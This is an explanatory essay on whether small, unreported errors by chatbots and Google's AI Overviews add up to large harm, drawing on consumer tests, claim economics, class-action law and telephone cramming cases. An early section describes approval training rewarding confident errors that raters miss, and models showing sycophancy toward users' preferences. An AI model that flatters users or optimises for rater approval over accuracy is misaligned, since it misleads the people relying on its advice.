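# AI errors too small to complain or sue over, and whether they add up to large damage

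## Why small losses go unreported

Diffuse harm is damage spread over so many people that each bears only a small part. Economists and lawyers have studied it for most of a century, in price-fixing, misleading advertising and pollution, because the usual remedies depend on someone losing enough to object. Chatbots and AI search tools are a newer possible source. They answer questions for very large numbers of people, and many of their mistakes are mild, such as a rule stated too broadly or a guess presented as fact.

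Travel insurance is one example. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. When asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that have abolished border checks between themselves. The requirement applies only to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents do not need. A reader who believed the answer might buy a policy they were not legally required to have. They would lose the price of the policy less whatever the cover was worth to them, perhaps a few pounds or nothing. Few would find out, and hardly anyone who did would complain to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, let alone sue it.

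Which? estimates from a survey of 4,189 adults that more than 25 million people in the UK use AI to search the web. Nobody knows how many of them received this answer, and OpenAI has since replaced the model that gave it. But one system answers a common question for everyone who asks it, so a mild error can reach many people before anyone corrects it. Can the total loss be large even if no single person has a reason to act?

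### How training can favour convincing errors

Small losses go unreported partly because of how companies build chatbots. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer usually puts it through approval training, which teaches it to produce answers that people rate highly. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model to predict the raters' choices and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. This works for most faults, because raters mark down rudeness, nonsense and any error they recognise, but they don't mark down errors they miss. If raters catch a certain kind of mistake one time in ten, training penalises it only a tenth as much as it should. If they also prefer firm answers to hedged ones, training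 can make the mistake more likely overall, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023), the legal scholar Kolt cites research in which more powerful models had a greater tendency to reinforce a user's own preferences, which researchers call sycophancy. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* describes a July 2026 test in which wrong answers sounded just like right ones and the models rarely flagged uncertainty. A paraplanner, someone who prepares the research behind a financial adviser's recommendations, put 121 money questions to 18 AI models, five times each. Across the 17 current models, 43% of answers passed. To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would think essential, so the failures include incomplete answers as well as false ones. Saturn, which commissioned the test,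 sells tools to financial advisers and has an interest in the result.

We would expect approval training to produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that approval training is the cause, because much of the text that models learn from is also confident. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, where a wrong solution receives no reward however well it reads. Everyday advice can seldom be checked this way. The errors that paid raters miss are likely to be the ones that users miss too.

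### The arithmetic of a claim

Suppose that N people follow the same faulty answer and each loses an amount L. Each notices the loss with probability d. Someone who has noticed will claim only if the chance of success, p, multiplied by the sum they can recover, r, is greater than the cost of claiming, c, which includes time and trouble as well as fees. The complaint threshold is the point at which p × r equals c. A "claim" here can be anything from a refund request to a lawsuit. For the group as a whole:

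- Total harm = N × L
- The firm's expected liability = N × d × p × r if p × r is greater than c, and zero if it is not
- The gap between them = N × (L − d × p × r) above the threshold, and the whole of N × L below it

When losses are above the threshold for claiming, the firm's bill falls gradually as victims become less likely to notice the error or win a claim. If people notice half the time, win half the time and recover their full loss when they win, the firm pays a quarter of the harm. Below the threshold nobody claims, so the firm pays nothing. The number of victims, N, does not affect whether any one of them claims, so a tenfold increase in users multiplies the harm by ten without making anyone more likely to complain.

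Lawyers use the term "negative-value claim" for a valid claim that costs more to bring than it can recover. Even a $40,000 loss leads to a negative-value claim if proving how a model arrived at its answer takes $60,000 of expert work.

In a hypothetical case, an AI error costs 50 million users $2 each, or $100 million in total. Filing a claim takes $15 worth of a user's time, so nobody files one, even if they are certain to get the $2 back. The developer could spend $10 million on a fix that would spare half of the users. This would save users $50 million, for a net gain to society of $40 million. But because the developer faces no claims, it would spend the $10 million and save nothing.

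In practice, a few people will pursue $2 out of principle. The table shows how many would have to do so for liability alone to justify the cost of the fix.

| Share of affected users who claim and recover $2 | Firm's bill without the fix | Saving from the fix | Firm's net result after paying $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | −$10 million |
| 1% | $1 million | $0.5 million | −$9.5 million |
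| 20% | $20 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 100% | $100 million | $50 million | +$40 million |

The developer breaks even on the fix only if ten million people claim, and they would spend $150 million worth of time to recover $20 million. If all fifty million claimed, they would spend $750 million worth of time to recover $100 million. Not claiming is therefore the sensible choice for each user, and as long as every claim has to be made separately, it is also cheaper for society. But the developer then receives no signal that the fix is worth making.

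The model simply adds up the losses, but the total would be smaller if errors stayed local and were corrected early. It also includes only the harm from one faulty answer. A tool that costs its users $2 here may save them $20 elsewhere and leave them better off overall, though the fix is still worth $50 million. The law affects p and r through a liability threshold, since courts compensate a loss only if it is of the right kind, large enough, and traceable to a provable cause. The firm has some control over c, the cost of claiming. A hard-to-find complaints page or a long telephone queue raises it, and many consumers give up after one unanswered message.

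### Four reasons for silence

In the standard case, people notice a small loss but don't report it because claiming $2 would cost them $15. Bronsteen and Fiss note in *The Class Action Rule* that any one victim would have to spend more on a lawyer than the lawsuit could return. American states passed consumer protection acts in the 1960s and 1970s partly for this reason. Butler and Johnston explain in *Reforming State Consumer Protection Liability* that individual consumers often had neither the incentive nor the means to pursue mass marketers, and that the older claims for fraud and breach of promise were too hard to prove to be much of a deterrent. When the small size of the loss is the only obstacle, making claims cheaper or raising the payout will help.

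Some of the losses that people report from AI advice are not especially small, however. *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (PBS News, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that stands to gain from distrust of free advice, and the respondents judged for themselves what had caused the loss. If the figure is accurate, these people each lost enough that a claim costing $15 to make would have been worthwhile whenever its chance of success was better than 15%. If they stayed quiet, they probably saw little chance of winning or blamed themselves for listening.

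Other losses go unnoticed, and then their size hardly matters. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, an account of the same tests at Which?, reports that when testers asked about compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight, all of the tools suggested that the disruption had to be the airline's fault. In fact the airline must prove that extraordinary circumstances were to blame, and even then it may owe money if it could reasonably have done more to get the passenger to their destination. The experts found the answers overly friendly to airlines. A passenger who drops a claim because of such an answer doesn't notice that any money is missing, so d in the model is close to zero, even though compensation for a flight can run to hundreds of pounds. The passenger then complains about neither the AI's error nor the airline.

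In the same tests, the testers asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The Isa is a British tax-free savings account, and its annual limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. A saver who followed the bad advice could well hear from the tax authority, but nobody writes to a passenger about unclaimed compensation. Making complaints cheaper would not help a passenger who does not know about the loss, and only someone who tests the answers from outside is likely to find the problem.

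Other losses show up clearly in statistics, but no single person can prove them. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected the advice that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gave in response to prompts from survey respondents, and simulated what would happen to people who followed it over a lifetime. The model recommended a larger share in equities (company shares) to men than to women. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts. The remaining third appeared when the researchers added a gender label to otherwise identical prompts (a paired test). According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Choukhmane teaches, the differences in investment advice compounded to roughly $50,000, or 4%, less wealth for women at age 60. If the wealth gap is proportional to the gap in equity share, the label alone would account for about $17,000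 of it.

This loss is not small, but a woman who looks at her retirement account at 60 sees the result of thirty years of wages, markets and her own decisions, and she cannot show what the model would have told her if it had taken her for a man. Lawyers might call this a probabilistic wrong, one that statistics can show for a group but that no single member can prove. It is also unclear whether she has lost anything. *AI Financial Advice* finds that following the model's advice would bring most respondents closer to life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how households should save and invest as they age. They would hold larger savings buffers, be more likely to own diversified funds, and reduce their equity share as they grew older. She may well be better off than she would have been without the model, even if she is behind where the advice given to a man would have put her.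 Equities also carry more risk, so the larger expected sum is not simply a better deal.

Finally, the loss may fall on the public rather than on the user. Kolt argues that organisations building AI systems do not themselves bear the diffuse harms their systems cause to society, and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. One of his examples is Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the site's moderators banned answers written with it, because they looked reliable, were often wrong, and arrived faster than anyone could check them. The people who posted the answers lost nothing, so they would have had no claim to bring even if suing were free. The harm fell on later readers, and on a store of knowledge that belonged to none of them in particular. Stack Overflow could respond because one organisation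 ran the forum and had a large stake in its quality, but most of what the public reads and believes has no such owner.

### Groups, lawsuits and regulators

The economist Mancur Olson gave the general form of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, because each member who acts spends their own time and money but receives only a fraction of the benefit, which they would get anyway if others did the work. A member has reason to act alone only if their share of the group's gain is worth more than all the time and money they would spend. In a small group, one member may have a large enough share to justify acting alone, much as Stack Overflow did. Large groups stay inactive unless someone compels the members to contribute or offers them a private reward for doing so.

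Olson's point applies more widely than the claim model, which concerns people trying to recover their own money. Suppose a single well-argued letter would persuade the developer to make the $10 million fix. The letter would be worth $50 million to users as a whole but, on average, only $1 to the person who wrote it. That is too little to justify an evening's work, so even a complaint that is certain to succeed may never be written. The developer, by contrast, is a single firm that saves $10 million by doing nothing and has nobody to organise.

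Lawyers had noticed the problem earlier and proposed a remedy. Kalven and Rosenfield (1941) wrote *The Contemporary Function of the Class Suit* while the New Deal agencies were taking shape in the United States. Nagareda (2008) explains in *Class Actions in the Administrative State* that the regulatory laws of the time dealt with wrongs such as securities fraud and monopoly, which were complicated to prove and for which each victim could recover too little to justify a lawsuit. Public agencies could act on the victims' behalf, but only as far as their budgets allowed, so Kalven and Rosenfield wanted private group lawsuits to run beside public enforcement, "to check and complement each other". Issacharoff (2012), in *Class Actions and State Authority*, still regards such negative-value claims as the clearest case for the class action, a single lawsuit that decides the similar claims of many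 people together. In the worked example, a $5 million lawsuit costs ten cents for each of the fifty million users, who each lost $2.

A group lawsuit requires somebody to have noticed the wrong and a court to accept that the claims are alike. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist and legal scholar Shavell (1984) named four considerations for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should set safety rules in advance. Liability has an advantage when private parties know more about an activity's risks than a public authority does, because it lets firms choose their own precautions. It also often has lower administrative costs, because courts act only after harm has occurred. The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could not pay in full for the harm it might do, or when it has a good chance of never being sued. In either case, the firm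 will take too little care if liability is its only incentive.

The developers of the main chatbots know far more about their systems than any agency does, and the largest of them could pay $100 million. By Shavell's criteria, the case for regulating mild errors therefore rests almost entirely on the chance that developers will escape suit, which is high for the reasons above. An agency would still lack the knowledge to write a rule for every answer a chatbot might give. Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern the activities typical of ordinary injury law, and that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. Slightly wrong advice fits neither description well, because each loss looks too minor for a regulator to bother with, but the losses spread much as pollution does.

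### When reputation and competition can replace complaints

A firm can have good reasons to fix an error that nobody will sue over. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers respond to a worsening product either by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Exit is usually easier for the customer, and it can be expensive for the firm. Suppose that each user in the worked example brings the developer $20 of profit a year. The $10 million fix then pays for itself within a year if it keeps 500,000 users, or 1% of those affected, from leaving. For claims alone to justify the same fix, ten million people had to make one. If most of the users are on a free service that earns $1 a year from each, the fix has to keep ten million of them from leaving to pay for itself in the same time.

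But a developer that sees subscriptions fall learns that something is wrong without learning what. A complaint about Schengen visas would have been more useful. Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones most likely to complain. Loyalty can help by keeping them long enough to speak up.

Users leaving a product can substitute for complaints only if they can judge what they are getting. They can judge a chatbot's speed or the quality of its prose, and they can often judge its computer code by running it. Advice about tax or legal rights is closer to what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it. In the survey by Which?, 47% of people who searched with AI trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. Frequent users may have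 learned from experience that the answers are mostly good, or people who trusted the tools may have used them more. Either way, frequent users are the most exposed to errors because they use the tools most, and they are also the least suspicious of the answers.

Independent testers can supply some of the information users lack, since one organisation pays for the test and millions of people can read the result. The scores that Which? published ranged from 55 out of 100 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity. ChatGPT, the most widely used tool in the survey, came second from bottom with 64. This suggests that accuracy on consumer questions had not decided which tool led the market. It doesn't show that buyers ignore accuracy, because the ranking was new and people also use chatbots for many other purposes. A bank that buys a model for thousands of staff has enough at stake to run its own tests,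 and the developer has enough to lose if the bank goes elsewhere. Individuals who pay may also get more accurate answers. In the Saturn test that Mint reported, paid models passed about 51% of the time and free ones 37%. Competition for paying customers does least for people who rely on free advice.

Users also need a better product to switch to. Hirschman pointed out that when all the firms in a market share the same fault, dissatisfied customers can keep moving among them indefinitely. Each firm gains some customers as it loses others, so none is under much pressure to improve. Switching would have helped with the Isa question, because three of the tools caught the mistake. On flight compensation, a passenger who distrusted one chatbot and tried the other five would have found the same slant in every answer, and would probably have taken the agreement as confirmation.

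## Unauthorised charges on telephone bills

In the 1990s and 2000s, many Americans paid monthly charges on their telephone bills for services they had never ordered. Regulators called the practice cramming. Most victims did not know about the charges, so few complained. Investigators later used billing records to measure some of the losses.

Cramming became possible when telephone companies opened their billing systems to outside sellers, which let a telephone number work like a credit card number. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Unauthorized Charges on Telephone Bills* (2011), a staff report on a year-long investigation, describes how a vendor obtained a number and claimed that its owner had bought a service such as voicemail or online photo storage. The vendor sent the number to a billing aggregator, a middleman with access to the phone companies' systems, and the phone company added the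 charge to the bill. When the customer paid, the phone company and the aggregator each kept a fee and passed on the rest. The phone companies had no process of their own for checking that the customer had agreed. Some vendors apparently copied numbers out of directories. Others had telemarketers call small businesses and read a long script to whichever clerk answered, until the clerk said yes.

The typical unauthorised charge was between $10 and $50 and recurred every month until someone stopped it. Madigan (2011), then attorney general of Illinois, testified to the Senate in *Unauthorized Charges on Telephone Bills* that most consumers did not expect a phone account to carry charges unrelated to phone service. The bill also included the vendors' charges in a single total, which some customers paid automatically. One woman in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cramming Case Studies* noticed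 only that her automatic payment to Verizon seemed to rise each month.

Some vendors had advice on which prices customers would overlook. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, sued Inc21, a San Francisco company. The judge's order, Alsup (2010), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Inc21.com Corporation et al*, describes a sheet of rules for vendors that investigators found in owner Roy Lin's drawer. One rule was never to bill more than $29.95 a month. The stated reason was that the average small business would mistake a charge within that limit for part of its phone costs and not review it for five months. Lin said that the sheet came from a competitor and that he had never read it. His own online business directory, GlobalYP, cost more, at $34.99.

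### How few customers noticed

For the lawsuit, the FTC hired an expert whose interviewers questioned 1,087 Inc21 customers. Nearly 97% said they had not agreed to buy the product, and only 5% knew the charge had appeared on their phone bill. The other 95% included people who did not remember or declined to answer. The survey may also have missed some customers who had spotted the charge and cancelled, so the share who ever noticed could be higher.

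A second check gave a similar result. Alsup ordered the company to write to its current customers, asking whether they had agreed to buy the service and warning that they might lose it if they did not reply. The company sent 10,924 letters and received 36 replies confirming a purchase. Many people ignore letters that look like advertising, so the missing replies do not prove that everyone else was charged without agreeing, but hardly anyone seems to have wanted to keep the service.

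In the claim model, the 5% is d, the chance that a person notices the loss. A customer who paid $29.95 a month for five months lost about $150. If a claim takes $15 worth of time, it is worth making whenever the chance of success is better than 10%, so many of these losses were well above the complaint threshold. But if only 5% of customers notice, the vendor repays 5% of the harm if all of them get their money back, and 2.5% if half do. Refunds alone would remove the profit only if every customer who noticed recovered twenty times what they had lost.

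Inc21's customers struggled to recover even the original sum. A former employee testified that phones rang unanswered, and that Roy's brother John told him the callers were "just customers who need assistance". Inc21 still handled about 90 complaints a week over unauthorised billing. When it had a recording that seemed to show consent, it offered little or nothing unless the customer threatened to go to the state attorney general or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. Another former employee said that half the recordings she had listened to appeared doctored.

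Phone companies relied on complaints to detect cramming, and suspended vendors that drew too many. But many customers contacted the vendor instead, using the details listed beside the charge. The Senate Commerce Committee obtained call records from daData, a company that ran dozens of vendors under different names. Over eight months in 2010, more than 200,000 people called to cancel for reasons such as not having authorised the service or not remembering it. In those months the phone companies forwarded 2,746 cramming complaints to daData, about one for every 73 of those calls. If the complaints had been spread evenly across the 48 vendors for which daData gave addresses, each would have drawn about seven a month.

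AT&T discovered unauthorised charges it had missed when it emailed 100 customers of a vendor called Streaming Flix. At an early count, 12 had replied that they never ordered the service, and none of the 12 had called AT&T to complain. Every customer who eventually replied said they had never ordered it.

The phone companies had a financial reason not to ask more often. Verizon earned $1 to $2 for each charge it placed, and the industry made more than $1 billion from third-party billing in a decade. Complaints also cost the companies money. AT&T estimated that handling third-party billing took more than $8 million of staff time a year, but one of its employees pointed out that the wholesale business received the revenue while customer service bore most of the expense.

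### Adding up the charges

Phone companies placed about 300 million third-party charges a year on landline bills, worth more than $2 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee obtained these totals from the companies. Its staff could not say precisely how many of the charges were unauthorised, but said the evidence suggested a "substantial percentage" were.

For part of that evidence, the staff phoned about 1,700 randomly chosen customers of ten vendors and spoke to more than 500, none of whom had authorised the charge. But the staff had picked vendors tied to three companies already under suspicion, so the result cannot be applied to all third-party billing, which also included satellite television and long-distance calls from legitimate firms. The average third-party charge works out at about $7, so many of the 300 million charges must have been smaller than a typical crammed charge.

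The figures for individual companies are firmer. Vendors linked to daData enrolled over 800,000 customers in two years and took in more than $50 million, or roughly $60 a customer. Vendors linked to all three companies took in a total of almost $90 million over a few years, most of it probably without permission. Hardly any customers used the services they were paying for. One vendor had enrolled more than 20,000 people in an online gaming service whose website listed no scores. A lawyer for the committee opened two games, clicked a few buttons and appeared on the all-time leaderboard.

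Later statements made the total sound better established than it was. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Rockefeller Releases Alarming Findings of Yearlong Committee Investigation Into Mystery Telephone Fees* (2011), said that "most" third-party charges appeared to be unauthorised, and LeBlanc later told the Senate the same in *Testimony of Travis LeBlanc*. In *Statement of Chairman Julius Genachowski*, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, cited the staff report for billions of dollars of damage a year. The report had given a figure of billions over a decade, and its $2 billion a year covered all third-party charges, authorised or not.

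The FCC estimated that cramming affected 15 to 20 million households a year, but the total loss also depends on how much each household paid and for how long. Fifteen million households would lose $150 million if each paid a single $10 charge, and $1.5 billion if each paid $20 a month for five months. The national total was therefore very uncertain, even with billing records.

### When a small harm to many people is substantial

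The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC explained what it would treat as unfair in a 1980 policy statement, and in 1994 Congress added a similar test to the Act, at 15 U.S.C. §45(n). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In the 1980 statement, the FTC ruled out trivial and speculative harms but said that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

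The agency can therefore add up the losses before asking whether they are large enough to matter. In the Inc21 case, the judge accepted that individual customers may have lost relatively little, but he found substantial injury because tens of thousands of them had together paid more than $37 million.

A low chance of noticing protects the firm in the claim model, but it helped the FTC under the unfairness test because it showed that customers could not reasonably have avoided the loss. Inc21 argued that customers could have disputed the charges or refused to pay. The judge replied that people who had never agreed to buy anything had no reason to search their bills for charges, and that those who did notice still had to put time and effort into seeking refunds. The company also could not show much benefit to offset the harm. It cited $350,000 it had spent on search advertising for customers,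 but 96% of those surveyed said they had received no service.

The FTC did not have to prove each customer's loss separately. It relied on the survey, more than forty customers' statements and the company's own records, and Alsup ordered restitution of $37,970,929.57. A customer could not have brought the same claim because the FTC Act gives private individuals no right to sue. The Supreme Court later narrowed the FTC's ability to obtain such orders in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that the provision the agency had usually relied on allows courts to stop a practice but not to order repayment.

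### From voluntary guidelines to carrier refunds

In 1974 Congress limited what credit card holders could lose through unauthorised charges and made card companies responsible for checking that charges were genuine. The FCC and the telephone industry chose voluntary guidelines in 1998 to deal with cramming, the placing of unauthorised charges on telephone bills. An industry representative told the Senat​e that companies had "a powerful self-interest" in solving the problem. More than ten years later, the Senate Commerce Committee found that cramming was still widespread.

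Meanwhile, agencies sued one vendor after another. The FTC won a $34.5 million judgment in 2007 over collect calls that nobody had made or received, and Florida and Illinois brought cases on behalf of thousands of residents. But closing a vendor did not always stop the people behind it. After Verizon suspended GlobalYP in 2005, Roy Lin applied to bill for an identical product and named his mother as president. AT&T tried banning whole categories of service. From 2009 it refused new vendors of voicemail and web hosting and stopped existing ones from enrolling more customers, but one of daData's vendors moved from voicemail to electronic fax.

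Other cases targeted the carriers, which controlled the bills. Between 2008 and 2010 the Florida attorney general settled with AT&T Mobility, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon Wireless, which agreed to refund customers and set disclosure standards for vendors. A carrier that has to pay refunds has a reason to check charges itself, whatever name the vendor uses.

In April 2012 the FCC adopted new landline billing rules to address charges it called "difficult-to-detect" (FCC 2012). Benton's *FCC Adopts Rules to Help Consumers Identify and Prevent Unauthorized Mystery Fees* reports that companies offering to block third-party charges had to tell customers so, and that all companies had to separate those charges more clearly from their own. The FCC asked for views on making companies get a customer's consent before adding third-party charges, but did not require it. Customers therefore still had to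 know about the charges to have them blocked.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 113-674* records that crammers were by then turning to mobile phones, where they billed through premium text messages. In July 2012 the FTC (2012) urged that mobile carriers be required to let customers block all third-party charges. A later committee report put the likely cost of mobile cramming at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the technology news site CIO. The four largest mobile carriers settled federal cases in 2014 and 2015 and agreed to pay refunds.

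### What carries over to AI

If a chatbot gives poor advice on flight compensation, its developer may hear as little about it as AT&T heard about Streaming Flix. The unfairness test could also apply to AI products, since it covers business practices in general and lets an agency add up small losses.

The rest of the test would be harder to meet. Inc21's customers got almost nothing for their money, while chatbot users get many useful answers along with the wrong ones. A developer can also argue that users chose to ask and that it warned them to check the reply. Inc21 made a similar argument about its welcome letters and lost, but its customers had never agreed to buy anything.

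Cramming also differs from chatbot errors in who receives the money. The vendor and its billing partners received what a crammed customer lost, so a court could use the vendor's receipts to decide how much it should repay. If ChatGPT persuades a traveller to buy insurance they don't need, the insurer receives the premium and OpenAI gets none of it. An agency would have to estimate the loss by comparing what happened with what the traveller would have done without the chatbot. That comparison was simple for cramming, because without the scheme the customer would have kept the money.

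Investigators could add up crammed charges because each one appeared on a bill with an amount and a vendor's name. Wrong AI answers leave no such record. A developer may keep conversations, but they seldom show whether the user followed the advice or what they lost as a result. Surveys would also help less, because while Inc21's customers could say at once whether they had ordered an online directory listing, a passenger who gave up a valid claim on a chatbot's advice might well say the chatbot had been helpful.

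## Wrong answers in Google's search summaries

In 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers, which it calls AI Overviews, above the links on many search pages. Google says more than 2 billion people a month see them, without having to choose an AI tool. A wrong answer doesn't leave a record the way an unauthorized charge on a phone bill does, so outsiders estimate how common errors are by running test searches and grading the answers.

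The best-known estimate is that Google's search summaries give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. It comes from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. The New York Times commissioned the estimate and published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

### What Oumi measured

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. It ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second. Many of the errors were minor. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, which is a year too late. Asked when the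 cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it reported no record of his induction but linked to the organisation's own list of members, which includes him.

Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported the summaries. According to the Times, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that these figures are based on fewer searches than the headline number. Oumi could assess only 1,609 answers for Gemini 3, and the 37% and 56% match a comparison of just 158 questions with usable results from both rounds. In that comparison, they are shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. On the same 158 questions, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, or about eight answers, while the number of correct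 answers without full support rose by about 30.

An answer can be correct even if its sources don't support it, but a reader then has trouble checking it. Oumi also used a strict standard, comparing each summary only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with page titles and addresses. By that standard, a third of all claims lacked support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared summaries with the full text of the cited pages and found that 11% of claims lacked support. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, did not mention another 7.0%, and contradicted one another on 1.4%.

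The two teams used different searches, so the choice of text may explain only part of the gap. Even the 11% could be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not read social media pages, and some weather pages had changed before the team collected them. If the social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%.

### How far Google's objections hold

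Google replied that the Oumi study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that one AI system had graded another, and that the questions do not resemble real searches.

The last objection has some merit. According to Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, OpenAI chose questions that had a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and that had drawn a false answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that choosing questions models have failed raises the error rate. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about everyday searches was "somewhat valid", though he also thought outside tests were crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest.

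SimpleQA could also understate the problem. Oumi marked only the answer to the question, so a summary that gave the right date for a law but overstated what the law requires would count as correct. Many everyday questions, such as whether an airline owes a passenger compensation, have no single short answer, so SimpleQA leaves them out.

The grading is harder to judge. GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided whether each answer was correct, and Oumi's own model decided whether the sources supported it. A person then checked a small sample. On 25 accurate summaries, Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives from Oumi's model, but he gives no such figures for GPT-5. When errors are rare, even a few grading mistakes can change the measured error rate a lot. If GPT-5 caught every real error but also marked 3% of the correct answers as wrong, a measured error rate of 9% would mean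 a true rate of about 6%.

Wrong reference answers can have the same effect. Google prefers a version called SimpleQA Verified, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about three percentage points. A three-point gap is small for most purposes, but it is a third of a 9% error rate.

In a test Google published, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, but it had no search results to work from. Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they use search results. The 9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the error rate on hard factual questions in February 2026. Nobody outside Google knows the rate for ordinary searches, and Google has released newer models since.

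### How many wrong summaries a year

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced a summary and one in ten summaries were wrong, there would be about 57 million errors an hour, which fits the Times's "tens of millions". Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches produce a summary and used the 9% error rate, which gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year.

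In two studies, far fewer than half of Google searches produced a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center, and about 18% of their searches produced one (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). In the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran a year later, the share was 13.7%.

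| Share of searches with a summary | Error rate | Wrong summaries a year | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (implied by the Times) | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| 50% (assumed by Chandler) | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 18% (Pew panel, 2025) | 9% | 81 billion | 9 million |
| 13.7% (trending searches, 2026) | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |

Both measured shares come from the United States, so neither is a world average, and sport made up half of the trending searches. Xu and colleagues got a summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the rest. Most searches were not phrased as questions, however, so those searches still produced nearly two-thirds of all the summaries. SimpleQA consists entirely of questions, so results on it are weak evidence of how accurate those summaries are.

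Seven million an hour is still a very large number. It includes every wrong museum date, though, and most of those cost nobody anything.

### From wrong summaries to losses

A wrong summary causes a loss only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. The total loss is the number of wrong summaries shown, multiplied by the share that people read, the share of those they believe, the share of those they act on, and the average loss when they act. The table gives a low and a high case. All the values below the first row are assumptions, though researchers have measured something close to a few of them.

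| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a year | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Shown with a summary | 14% | 50% |
| Summary is wrong | 3% | 9% |
| Wrong summaries shown | 21 billion | 225 billion |
| Read | 40% | 80% |
| Believed, if read | 50% | 90% |
| Acted on, if believed | 0.1% | 2% |
| Actions based on a wrong summary | 4.2 million | 3.24 billion |
| Average cost per action | $1 | $10 |
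| Total loss a year | $4.2 million | $32.4 billion |

The high total is more than 7,000 times the low one. The number of wrong summaries accounts for only about an elevenfold difference. The rest comes from the four factors that follow it in the chain, which we know much less about. A better accuracy test would therefore do little to narrow the range.

Spread over 2 billion users, the low case comes to about a fifth of a cent per user a year, and the high case to about $16, made up of separate $10 losses. If a claim takes $15 worth of time, as in the earlier worked example, none of those losses is worth claiming. By June 2026 a German court had held Google liable for false answers in its summaries (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*), but a searcher who has lost $10 is unlikely to sue.

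The best evidence on reading and checking comes from clicks. In the Pew data, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the type of query and each person's habits.

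Their study was observational, and they collected the search pages in April, so the pages may differ from what some people saw in March. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen that supports the finding. In that experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied. Few people therefore seem to check the sources, but clicks don't show whether someone read the summary closely, skimmed it or ignored it.

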